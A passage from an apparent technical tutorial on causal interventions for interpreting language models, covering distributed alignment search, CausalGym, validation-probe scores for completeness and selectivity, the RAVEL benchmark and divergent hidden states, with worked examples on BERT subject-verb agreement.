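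A low IIA can also mean that the researcher swapped the wrong part. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network that checks whether two statements, p and q, are both true (1) or not. Its hidden state has two entries:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose p = 0 and q = 1 in the base, and both are 1 in the source. Taking p from the source should change the output to "true". But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". The swap fails because each entry of the hidden state mixes p and q. If the researcher rotates the hidden state by 20 degrees, p and q fall on separate axes and every swap works.

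Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such axes from data. In its simplest form, it learns one direction *a*, a vector of length 1, and swaps only the position along it:

h′ = b + ((s − b)·a)a

The result matches the source along *a* and the base in every perpendicular direction. Features that need more room can have several perpendicular directions. Training adjusts *a* to make the expected answers as likely as possible:

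min over a: −Σ log p(y_s | b, with the swap from s)

Here y_s is the answer expected after the swap, and the sum runs over the training pairs. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

In the example, swapping along the earlier probe's direction, (0.6, 0.8), gives (2.56, 0.08). If the model chooses only between "lock" and "locks", this leaves the probability of "lock" at 12%, for a loss of 2.13. Swapping along (0, 1) raises the probability to 60% and cuts the loss to 0.51, so (0, 1) is the better direction under DAS's objective. Trained on this pair alone, DAS would find roughly (−0.55, 0.83), which raises the probability to 84%. This is higher than the 77% in the source sentence because the objective rewards a strong effect, even one stronger than the source sentence has.

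Unlike a probe, DAS needs matched pairs of sentences and the expected answer after each swap. Both are easy to generate for agreement but harder to find for hypernyms, because changing the relation between two words usually means changing one of the words.

DAS trains on the model's answers, so it shares some of HDMI's circularity, and a high score on the training pairs shows little. Researchers have to test the direction on new pairs and compare it with controls. Even then, DAS may succeed through a mechanism that the unaltered model does not use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines the unnatural hidden states that swaps can produce.

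### CausalGym

Most early tests covered one or two phenomena. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) extended them to 29 grammatical tasks, including agreement, words like "any" that need a negative context, and questions with a displaced object. They adapted 28 of these from SyntaxGym, a set of grammatical tests with fewer than 50 items each, by turning its items into templates that generate many more. In a typical pair, "The author near the senators" calls for "is" and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are", though both are grammatical and contain the same distractor, "senators".

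They measured the effect of a swap by how much it changed the odds between the two answers:

effect = log[ (p(y_b) / p(y_s)) × (p′(y_s) / p′(y_b)) ]

Here y_b is the base's answer, and p and p′ are probabilities before and after the swap. If a swap moves "locks" from 0.40 to 0.10 and "lock" from 0.05 to 0.30, the effect is log(8 × 3), or about 3.2. Unlike IIA, this measure can show an effect even if the preferred answer stays the same. If the model originally favoured "locks" by 100 to 1, an effect of 3.2 would leave it favouring "locks" by about 4 to 1.

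Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing a direction in nine Pythia models. For each task they used 400 training and 100 test examples. At each layer they took the largest effect across positions in the sentence, then averaged these effects over the layers. They also built a control like Hewitt and Liang's by replacing the two correct answers with arbitrary words, so that the correct answer was, for example, "dog" after a singular subject and "give" after a plural one.

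| Model size | DAS | Probe | Difference in means | DAS minus control | Probe minus control | Difference in means minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

"Difference in means" uses the direction between the two groups' average hidden states. Random directions had an effect of at most 0.05 in any model.

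DAS had by far the largest raw effects, but subtracting the control removes most of its lead, and the ordinary linear probe then does better in models with 160 million parameters or more. The probe's effect is larger after the subtraction than before, which can happen only if some of its swaps made the control's arbitrary answer less likely.

The directions DAS found for the real tasks may still be right. DAS learned a separate direction for "dog" and "give", and its success there shows only that a large effect is possible without a grammatical mechanism. The raw effect of DAS is therefore weak evidence for such a mechanism. A probe's smaller effect is harder to dismiss because the probe was never trained on the model's answers.

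Arora and colleagues also followed the 1-billion-parameter model through training. On a task with a displaced object, swaps at training step 2,000 worked at the word that introduces the clause, the next article and the last word. After step 10,000, they also worked at the main verb. DAS found some effect even before training began, so its results for early snapshots need caution. However, the probe largely identified the same positions as most important.

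### A relation made of two words

A swap can work perfectly and still depend on particular words. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on an inference task much like Rozanova and colleagues' task, with sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using DAS, they found a part of the layer 9 hidden state that seemed to carry whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%.

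They then searched within that part and found a smaller part that carried the identity of the premise's word, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT had stored both words there, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same check on a network trained to compare pairs of objects gave about 51%, close to chance, so that network did represent "same" or "different" separately from the objects.

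Both figures come from the pairs used to train DAS, so testing on new words might also have exposed the problem. In the agreement example, a direction that encoded the word "boys" would change "locks" to "lock" just as well as one that encoded "plural", but the "boys" direction should fail when the sentence uses "girls" instead.

### Directions that work across constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested how far a direction transfers. In "I know who the man liked", the filler "who" stands for the object of "liked", leaving a gap after the verb. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it still needs an object, such as "him". A model that tracks the filler should predict a full stop after the first and an object after the second.

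The study covers seven constructions with the same dependency, including relative clauses ("The boy who the man liked was...") and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). Boguraev and colleagues trained DAS on all but one and tested it on the one left out. They also varied animacy (whether the missing object is a person, "who", or a thing, "what"), which should not affect the grammar.

Their regression for Pythia-1.4B implies these average effects, in CausalGym's units:

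| Position of swap | Trained constructions, same animacy | Trained constructions, other animacy | New construction, same animacy | New construction, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.16 | 1.98 | 0.54 |
| Article | 3.97 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| Noun | 2.99 | 1.59 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 7.09 | 10.83 | 6.77 |

The directions transferred much better to new constructions than to two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other had the same possible answers, a full stop or an object, but the answer depended on the verb, since "ran" can end a sentence and "liked" needs an object. The lack of transfer to this second control makes it unlikely that DAS had just learned to add a full stop.

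Directions learned on single-clause sentences had little effect around the start of a second clause and became effective again only towards that clause's verb. Directions also tended to transfer better from common constructions to rare ones than the reverse, though relative clauses, the most common construction, were an exception.

### The lexical boost

At most positions, changing the animacy reduced the effect more than changing the construction did. Boguraev and colleagues call the advantage of matching animacy a "lexical boost". In psycholinguistics, this term refers to the finding that people are more likely to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered if the new sentence shares words with the old one.

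On the trained constructions, a change of animacy leaves only 29% of the effect at the filler but 61% at the verb. Animacy should make no difference if the model represented the gap entirely separately from words, whereas a direction learned with "who" should have no effect with "what" if each word had its own representation of the gap. The larger share at the verb would be expected if the model starts from the word "who" and gradually computes something more general, although the swaps at the verb are also closer to the answer.

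The boost does not isolate the effect of animacy, because switching from people to things also changed the verbs (from "liked" to "built", for example) and the alternative answer (from "him" to "it"). Those changes could make the boost larger. On the other hand, the full stop was a possible answer in both conditions, which could make transfer look better than it is.

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, trained on about 100 million words to approximate what a child hears by age 12. They compared questions ("What did the student read?") with topicalization, a rare construction that moves the object to the front ("The book, the author read").

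| DAS trained on | Effect on questions | Effect on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The effects grew from about 0.8 after 1 million tokens of training to these values after 100 million. Matching animacy added 0.67 on average, but that average includes early snapshots with small effects, so it isn't comparable with the larger boosts in Pythia.

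Desai and Nair conclude that the model learned representations specific to items and constructions instead of a single general one. Their results support a milder conclusion, since the directions kept well over half of their effect on the other construction. The absolute effect sizes are hard to interpret. Desai and Nair call an effect above 8 strong, based on CausalGym, but DAS also achieved much of its effect there when the answers were arbitrary. The weak effects early in training are some evidence that DAS cannot produce a large effect in every model, though a trained model may have more structure for DAS to exploit.

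A direction that depends on the words in a sentence sometimes describes English better than one that ignores them. For example, English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw" more readily than "I know what he hates art and loves", though both take the object from the second of two joined verb phrases. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) found the same pattern in 25 language models, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 between the models' predictions and human ratings. They then trained DAS on ordinary questions in three of the models and applied the resulting directions to 33 joined verb phrases. The swaps worked best where the model predicted a gap.

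### New vocabulary and other languages

As with probes, a test of DAS needs new words as well as new sentences. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) tested DAS on new templates with an entirely separate vocabulary. The directions DAS had found for filler-gap sentences did poorly on this test set, while activation patching gave similar results on familiar and unfamiliar words.

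Activation patching involves no training, so it can't overfit to particular words. But it copies everything at the chosen site, which makes it better at locating a mechanism than at isolating a feature. In Pythia-1B, it identified three attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Strengthening these heads improved or maintained accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap sentences in nearly all cases, which is evidence independent of DAS that the mechanism is located there. The failure of DAS is hard to attribute to the change in words alone, because the templates also changed. With only 200 sentence pairs per construction, the training data may also have had too little variety for DAS to find a general direction.

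Testing in another language also changes the words. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) trained DAS in one language and tested it in others, using fifteen languages and four models. For number agreement, they learned a direction from the English "The man/men near the cabinet" and "is/are", then tested it on the Italian "L'uomo/Gli uomini vicino alla tavola" and "è/sono". They also tested pronoun gender and filler-gap sentences.

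They used three controls, whose expected results differ:

| Control | Example for agreement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | "dog" and "give" instead of "is" and "are" | No transfer |
| Another phenomenon | A number direction tested on pronoun gender | No transfer |
| New correct answers | "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are" | Transfer |

In this random-answer control, the researchers take a direction that DAS trained on real answers and check that it does not affect the choice between "dog" and "give". In CausalGym's version, DAS trains on the random answers.

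Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than it was on the random answers and the other phenomena. It was also stronger between languages with similar grammar. For agreement, each standard deviation of grammatical distance reduced the effect by about 0.4 to 0.6. The model therefore seems to share much between languages, but it doesn't seem to have a single number feature that works equally well in all of them.

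For agreement, transfer to the new correct answers, "has" and "have", was consistently and significantly stronger than to the random words, so the directions did more than raise the probability of "are". For filler-gap sentences, the difference had the expected sign but was not significant at most positions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that this is partly because that comparison included fewer languages. Even so, the evidence for the filler-gap directions is weaker than for the agreement directions.

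Boguraev and colleagues take the results with the new answers as evidence against another explanation, that the model maps "men" and "uomini" to nearly the same vector and DAS has found a link between translations. But this control changes the answers and keeps the subject nouns, so a direction tied to the shared meaning of "men" and "uomini" could still make "have" more likely. The finding that the effect varies with grammatical similarity is better evidence against the translation explanation, though similar languages also tend to share more related words and tokens.

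Changing the subjects and the verbs separately, as *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does, would help show whether a direction depends on particular words. One test replaces the subjects with 13 new nouns, such as "lawyer" and "painter", and keeps the rest of the template. The other keeps the original subjects and replaces the answers with 36 verb pairs, such as "runs" and "run". If a direction passes the test with new verbs but fails with new subjects, it probably depends on the original nouns.

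Invented nouns give the strictest version of the subject test. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* first found number directions using real nouns, then taught the models new nouns from either text or images. Swaps along the original directions generally still shifted the verb the right way. In most comparisons, whether the model had learned a noun's number from text or images made no visible difference. An effect above zero is weak evidence, and some of it may come from the ending of a word like "wugs". But the directions can't have relied on stored associations between these nouns and verbs, because the researchers fixed them before the models learned the nouns.

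## Checking that only the intended feature changed

Suppose a researcher edits BERT's hidden state at [MASK] in "the boy with the key [MASK] the door" to make the subject plural, and the prediction changes from "locks" to "lock". BERT may be using the subject's number. But if the edit also made "key" look plural, BERT may have matched the verb to the nearest noun instead.

An unchanged prediction is just as ambiguous, because BERT may not use the subject's number or the edit may not have changed it. The same ambiguity made it hard to interpret the RoBERTa experiment in which deleting the correct answer itself barely lowered accuracy.

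The researcher therefore has to examine the altered hidden state before interpreting the prediction. Canby and colleagues propose two measures for this. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target feature, and selectivity measures how little it changed other features.

### Validation probes

The probe that guided an edit can't also judge it, because the edit was designed to change that probe's output.

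Canby and colleagues instead use validation probes, which are not used to make the edit. They train these probes on separate sentences, using only unaltered hidden states. One probe predicts the target feature, and another predicts each feature that should stay the same. They use the probability that a probe gives to "plural" to estimate how strongly the hidden state encodes "plural".

Canby and colleagues made the grammatical numbers of the subject and the nearest noun independent only in the data for the validation probes. They deliberately left the natural correlation in the data for the probes that guide the edits, since researchers can't always remove such correlations in practice. An edit may therefore change the nearest noun's number along with the subject's, and the validation probes should detect this.

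### From probabilities to scores

Each score compares two probability distributions, p and q, using total variation distance:

δ(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

The sum runs over the feature's possible values. For a feature with two values, δ is the difference between the two probabilities of "plural".

For a counterfactual intervention, completeness is:

c = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)

P_after is the validation probe's output for the altered hidden state, and P_goal gives the target value a probability of 1, so c equals the probability of the target value under P_after.

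For concept removal, the goal is to give all k values the same probability:

c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) δ(P_after, P_uniform)

The factor k / (k − 1) makes the score run from 0 to 1.

Selectivity compares a validation probe's output for some other feature before and after the edit:

s = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

Here m = max(1 − min P_before, max P_before), the largest possible change from the original output. If there are several other features, s is the average over them.

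Canby and colleagues average c and s over the test sentences to get C and S. Reliability is their harmonic mean:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

The following invented numbers show two edits to the sentence about the boy and the key:

| | Before | After setting the subject to plural | After deleting its number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the subject is plural | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Probability that the nearest noun is plural | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
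| Completeness | | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Selectivity | | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reliability | | 0.82 | 0.45 |

Setting the subject to plural gives the target value a probability of 0.90, which is the completeness score. It also changes the probability for the nearest noun by 0.20 out of a possible 0.80, so selectivity is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. Reliability is 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / 1.65 = 0.82.

The deletion should have brought the subject's probability to 0.50, but the probability is still 0.35 away from that. With two values (k = 2), k / (k − 1) is 2, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.30. The nearest noun's probability changed by only 0.08, which gives a selectivity of 0.90.

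An edit that does nothing would have a completeness of 0.03 and a selectivity of 1. The ordinary average of those scores is 0.52, which looks respectable, but the harmonic mean is only 0.06.

### The agreement experiment on BERT

Canby and colleagues used 40% of their Wikipedia sentences to train validation probes, 40% to train the probes used for the interventions, and the remaining 20%, about 305,000, for testing. Without intervention, BERT preferred the correct verb in 98.62% of the test sentences.

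They ran each method at many strengths, including 29 values of ε between 0.005 and 5 for the gradient methods. These are the final-layer scores at the strength with the highest reliability:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | α = 0.1 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 | ε = 0.112 |
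| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, gradient | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 | ε = 0.112 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, gradient | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 | ε = 0.112 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 8 directions |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 33 directions |

The gradient methods, including AutoAttack (a combination of several adversarial attacks), changed the subject's number fairly thoroughly but also disturbed the number of the nearest noun. INLP and RLACE disturbed the nearest noun's number much less but left the subject's number largely readable. In general, stronger edits changed the intended feature more thoroughly (higher completeness) but also disturbed other features more (lower selectivity).

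More reliable edits also tended to affect BERT's predictions more. AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb in nearly every sentence at most of the strengths tested. The gradient methods could cause as many errors, but only at strengths above the one where they were most reliable. Canby and colleagues take the overall trend as support for their measures, but they don't claim it proves that BERT uses the subject's number.

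The validation probe may be responsible for part of the trend. As with HDMI, a probe on the final layer may partly detect the upcoming verb form, in which case any edit that changes the verb will also look complete. The probe probably detects more than the verb form, since it identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy. If this accuracy and BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb come from comparable sentences, the probe must have been right in over half of the cases where BERT chose the wrong verb.

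The selectivity scores are less well supported. The validation probe for the nearest noun was 88.4% accurate, but always answering "singular" would be about 82% accurate. Such a probe can miss real changes in the noun's number or respond to changes in something else. The comparison between methods is therefore more trustworthy than any individual selectivity score.

### Why the best method depends on the layer

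AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. In layers 1 to 9, all three gradient methods did better than AlterRep, and the best results of any layer came from FGSM and PGD in layer 4. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number more linearly in its later layers. The final layer has to encode the answer in a form that a linear output step can use. Earlier states still pass through many nonlinear steps, so they can hold information in more complicated forms that a linear method misses. If they are right, evidence that the final layer encodes a feature linearly may not apply to earlier layers. Where a linear edit is enough, a more flexible one may only add unintended changes to other features.

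Linear validation probes ranked the methods in the same order in each layer as the reported nonlinear probes, although AlterRep's lead in the last layers was smaller. This suggests that the ranking isn't due to nonlinear probes favouring nonlinear edits. In the abstract of the published version (December 2025), Canby and colleagues report that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones. That version adds GPT-2 and three Pythia models.

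Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change designed to fool one classifier also fools others trained on similar data. A gradient edit in layer 4 could therefore fool the validation probe as well as the probe that guided it. Measuring the edit's effect on BERT's predictions would help rule this out, but Canby and colleagues did so only for edits to the final layer.

### The case against removing a feature

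In this experiment, INLP used probes to delete the subject's grammatical number and had a completeness score of 0.33. AlterRep used the same probes to reverse the number, but its score was 1.00.

Canby and colleagues argue that the low scores probably result from trying to remove a feature at all, rather than from any weakness of INLP or RLACE. Changing the subject of "the boy with the keys" to plural corresponds to a real phrase, "the boys with the keys", but deleting its number does not, because every English subject is singular or plural. BERT never produces a hidden state without number, so the validation probes are not trained on the kind of state that removal is meant to create.

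The mismatch is real, but it also casts doubt on the scores. If a validation probe has never seen a state without number, its output for one is hard to interpret. A completeness of 0.33 means that, on average, the probe gave about 83% probability to one of the two values. There are two very different ways this could happen:

- The probe gives 83% to "singular" for singular subjects and to "plural" for plural ones. The deletion has clearly failed.
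- The probe gives 83% to "singular" for every sentence. Its output then contains no information about the subject, and the deletion may have worked perfectly.

Completeness is almost the same in both cases. Reporting the validation probe's accuracy after the deletion would distinguish them.

The uniform goal of 50% is also debatable. About 70% of the subjects are singular, so a probe with no evidence might reasonably output 70% for "singular". A perfect deletion would then score only 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60. Canby and colleagues reply that a validation probe should measure what the hidden state encodes, not predict the most likely label, and that a probe would learn to output 70% only if it trained on altered states. This is a good reason not to expect 70%, but it doesn't justify expecting 50%.

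Training a new probe on the altered states would show whether any information about number survives. Canby and colleagues object that a new probe may find information that BERT can't use, because BERT's parameters stay fixed and it can't learn to recover what an edit has hidden. They are right, but the new probe is still useful as a second test. If it also fails to find number, a low completeness score probably reflects the validation probe's unfamiliarity with altered states.

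In some real sentences, the subject's grammatical number is ambiguous. "The sheep [MASK] the road" can take "crosses" or "cross", so its hidden state should not strongly favour singular or plural. If validation probes give the two values roughly equal probabilities on such sentences, their output after a deletion is easier to trust. But a subject that could be singular or plural is different from one with no number, and the goal of equal probabilities does not distinguish between them.

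Testing two removal methods is also not enough to reject the whole approach. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that two alternatives to INLP removed information more selectively. Mean projection deletes the direction between the group averages, and LEACE calculates an edit in one step that removes everything a linear classifier could use. The evidence better supports the conclusion that INLP and RLACE scored poorly on this test, and that a counterfactual intervention is easier to check because its intended result corresponds to real sentences.

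### HDMI's scores

HDMI pushes the hidden state towards the target word without using a probe. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* scores it with validation probes on the Wikipedia agreement sentences and on tasks from CausalGym, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. These are some of the reliability scores:

| Task | Llama: HDMI | Llama: AlterRep | Llama: FGSM | Pythia: HDMI | Pythia: AlterRep | Pythia: FGSM |
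|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Subordinate clause with a prepositional phrase | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Cleft | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Filler-gap, hierarchy | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Filler-gap, subject | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

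On the Wikipedia sentences, HDMI scored 0.94 for completeness and 0.81 for selectivity in Llama, and 0.93 and 0.85 in Pythia. A variant that raised the target verb's score without lowering the original verb's had almost the same selectivity in Llama, but its completeness was 0.74.

HDMI's clearest loss was on the filler-gap task with a subject gap in Llama, where it had perfect completeness but a selectivity of only 0.47, compared with 1.00 for FGSM. FGSM also beat HDMI on three other tasks in the table, though only narrowly on two of them. On a filler-gap task with a prepositional phrase, AlterRep did better than HDMI in Llama, and FGSM and PGD did slightly better in Pythia.

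HDMI was more consistent between models than its competitors, perhaps partly because of problems with the competitors' probes. On some Pythia tasks, the probes behind AlterRep, FGSM and PGD were only about 70% accurate until the researchers gave them more training data. The paper also lists only three values of ε (0.5, 1 and 10) for the gradient methods, compared with 29 in the BERT experiment. FGSM's completeness of 0.58 and selectivity of 0.33 on the Wikipedia sentences in Llama may therefore be due more to the settings than to the method.

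The selectivity scores on CausalGym have a more basic problem, because most of its tasks have no labelled environmental property. The paper instead uses the most recent preposition among the last 12 tokens. The possible values are "of", "in", "with" or "by", another preposition, and none. The preposition should not affect the answer, but an edit is also unlikely to disturb it.

In some tasks, the preposition may not vary. "John walked because [MASK]" and "Jane walked because [MASK]" contain no preposition, so a probe could always predict "none" and be correct. On that task and three others, every method had a selectivity of exactly 1.0000 in both models. Reliability on these tasks depends only on completeness, so HDMI's perfect scores there are not evidence that it left the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

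The Wikipedia scores are more informative because their environmental property is the grammatical number of a noun that could compete with the subject. But selectivity still covers only the one feature that someone chose to measure. An edit could change the verb's tense, or erase the information that the sentence is about a door, and still have a selectivity of 1.

Measuring more features helps, but averaging their scores can hide serious damage to one of them. If an edit lowers one feature's score to 0.20 and leaves nine others at 1.00, the average is still 0.92. It is better to report each feature's score alongside the average, and to include among them the cues that the model is most likely to use as shortcuts.

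### RAVEL: checking swaps by asking other questions

Researchers can sometimes check an edit without validation probes by asking the model about the other features. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that does this for interchange interventions. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each has several attributes, such as a city's country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

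A typical test takes the part of the hidden state that supposedly encodes a city's continent and replaces the value for Paris with the value for Tokyo. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The benchmark has three scores:

- Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute.
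- Iso is the share of swaps after which the model keeps the original value of another attribute, averaged over the other attributes.
- Disentangle is (Cause + Iso) / 2.

Cause corresponds to completeness and Iso to selectivity, but both are measured from the model's answers, so they show whether the swap changed information in a form that the model uses. Both can be measured this way because the edit is at the last token of the city's name, and different questions can follow the same name. An edit at [MASK] in BERT's last layer affects only one prediction, so the researcher can't ask a different question and needs validation probes instead.

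Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, using examples it answered correctly before any swap. They measured Disentangle (%) both on new entities and on new prompts:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap of the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe, as in RLACE | 48.8 | 50.9 |
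| Learned selection of vector entries | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Ordinary DAS learns only to change the target attribute. Multi-task DAS (MDAS) adds a training penalty for changing the others:

loss = L_Cause + average of L_Iso over the other attributes

The Disentangle scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that changes nothing would score about 50%, with an Iso of 100% and a Cause near 0%. Swapping the whole vector scores below that, and even MDAS scores only 10 to 16 points above it.

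In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose which tokens and directions to swap. When they required this network to treat the two inputs alike and trained it on all five entity types together, its swaps in Llama3-8B changed the target attribute of Nobel laureates 2.0% of the time and preserved the other attributes 98.8% of the time. The harmonic mean of these scores is 3.9%, which reflects the failure to change the target more clearly than their average of 50.4%.

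The best version of HyperDAS, with a separate network for each type, had a Disentangle score of 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for MDAS on the same model. Sun and colleagues also found that such a network could score well on both Cause and Iso without separating the attributes, by detecting whether the question was about the target attribute and making the swap only if it was. They prevented this by hiding the question's attribute from the network, but the example shows that high scores on both measures do not guarantee that an edit changes only the intended feature.

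Cause and Iso tend to trade off, as completeness and selectivity do. When Huang and colleagues swapped a larger part of the hidden state, Cause usually rose and Iso fell. Iso for a city's country improved from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a poor score at one layer does not mean that the model never separates the attributes.

Some pairs of features remained hard to separate, including country and language, and latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that the model stores them together. In such cases, low selectivity is evidence about how the model stores the features, as well as a defect of the edit.

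Iso can also penalise a model for being consistent. If a swap changes Paris's country from France to Japan, its continent should also change from Europe to Asia, but the benchmark counts the change of continent as an error. Validation probes have the same problem. When one feature logically determines another, as country determines continent, a selectivity score should either exclude the second feature or require it to change.

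Later work still uses the benchmark. *MIB* (2025) confirmed that swapping the whole vector fails to isolate an attribute, while DAS did well in the middle layers. *SAEBench* (2025) adapted Cause and Iso to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many features. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used MDAS to separate a city's language from its other attributes in Llama-3.1-8B.

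### Choosing the strength of an intervention

A researcher can use completeness and selectivity to choose a strength before looking at the model's predictions:

1. List the features that should stay the same and train a validation probe for each. Check that every probe clearly beats always giving the most common value.
2. Set aside some sentences for choosing the strength, separate from those used to train the probes and from the final test.
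3. On these sentences, apply the edit at a wide range of strengths, including zero, and compute completeness and selectivity at each.
4. Choose the strength with the highest reliability. If its completeness or selectivity falls below a minimum set in advance, try another method or layer.
5. Run the final test at that strength, and report the results at neighbouring strengths too.

These invented scores for a gradient method show why the order matters:

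| ε | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Verbs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 95% |

Reliability is highest at ε = 0.1, where 55% of the verbs change. The largest effect is at ε = 0.5, where 95% change, but at that strength the edit also badly disturbs the nearest noun's number. The same ε can be too weak for one feature and too strong for another, so a comparison between features should use a separately chosen strength for each and report the completeness achieved.

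It helps to compute selectivity separately for singular and plural nearest nouns. If an edit towards "plural" also pushes the nearest noun towards "plural", the damage will show in "the boy with the key" but may not show in "the boy with the keys", where that noun is already plural.

The validation probe can help explain why 45% of verbs stay the same at ε = 0.1. If it still gives "singular" the higher probability in most of those sentences, the edit was probably too weak there. If it gives "plural" a high probability, it is more likely that the model's choice of verb does not depend on the feature.

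## Checking that the altered model still works as it normally does

Validation probes can show that an edit made the subject plural and left the nearest noun unchanged, but they don't show how the later layers process the altered hidden state. BERT may predict "lock" by the same steps it uses for real sentences with plural subjects. Or the edit may have created a hidden state that no sentence produces and activated neurons (single units within a layer) that are normally inactive in such sentences. BERT gives the expected answer in both cases, but only the first is evidence about how it handles agreement.

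### Ordinary parts in unusual combinations

A swap might seem safe because both of its ingredients come from real sentences. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues show why it isn't. Suppose the ordinary hidden states of some class fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one state lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is:

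√(r² + r²) = √2 · r ≈ 1.41r

Both original states are on the edge of the disc, and the mixture is well outside it. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that always contains such mixtures is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, every value of one entry can occur with every value of the others. DAS, which swaps along learned directions, has the same problem, but the box would have to line up with those directions instead.

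In Llama-based models, DAS swaps, reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, and edits that add the difference between two group averages all produced hidden states that departed measurably from the ordinary ones. The findings of such experiments can still be correct, because some departures have no consequences.

### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the model's computation. For example, if W is the next weight matrix and v is a direction with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding any multiple of v to the activation h changes nothing from there on.

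A harmful departure activates a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but can affect the answer. Grant and colleagues build a small example with a four-entry hidden state and three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than 0, and "B" otherwise. There are two ordinary states of each class. The intervention adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state:

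| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A state (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B state (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B state (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
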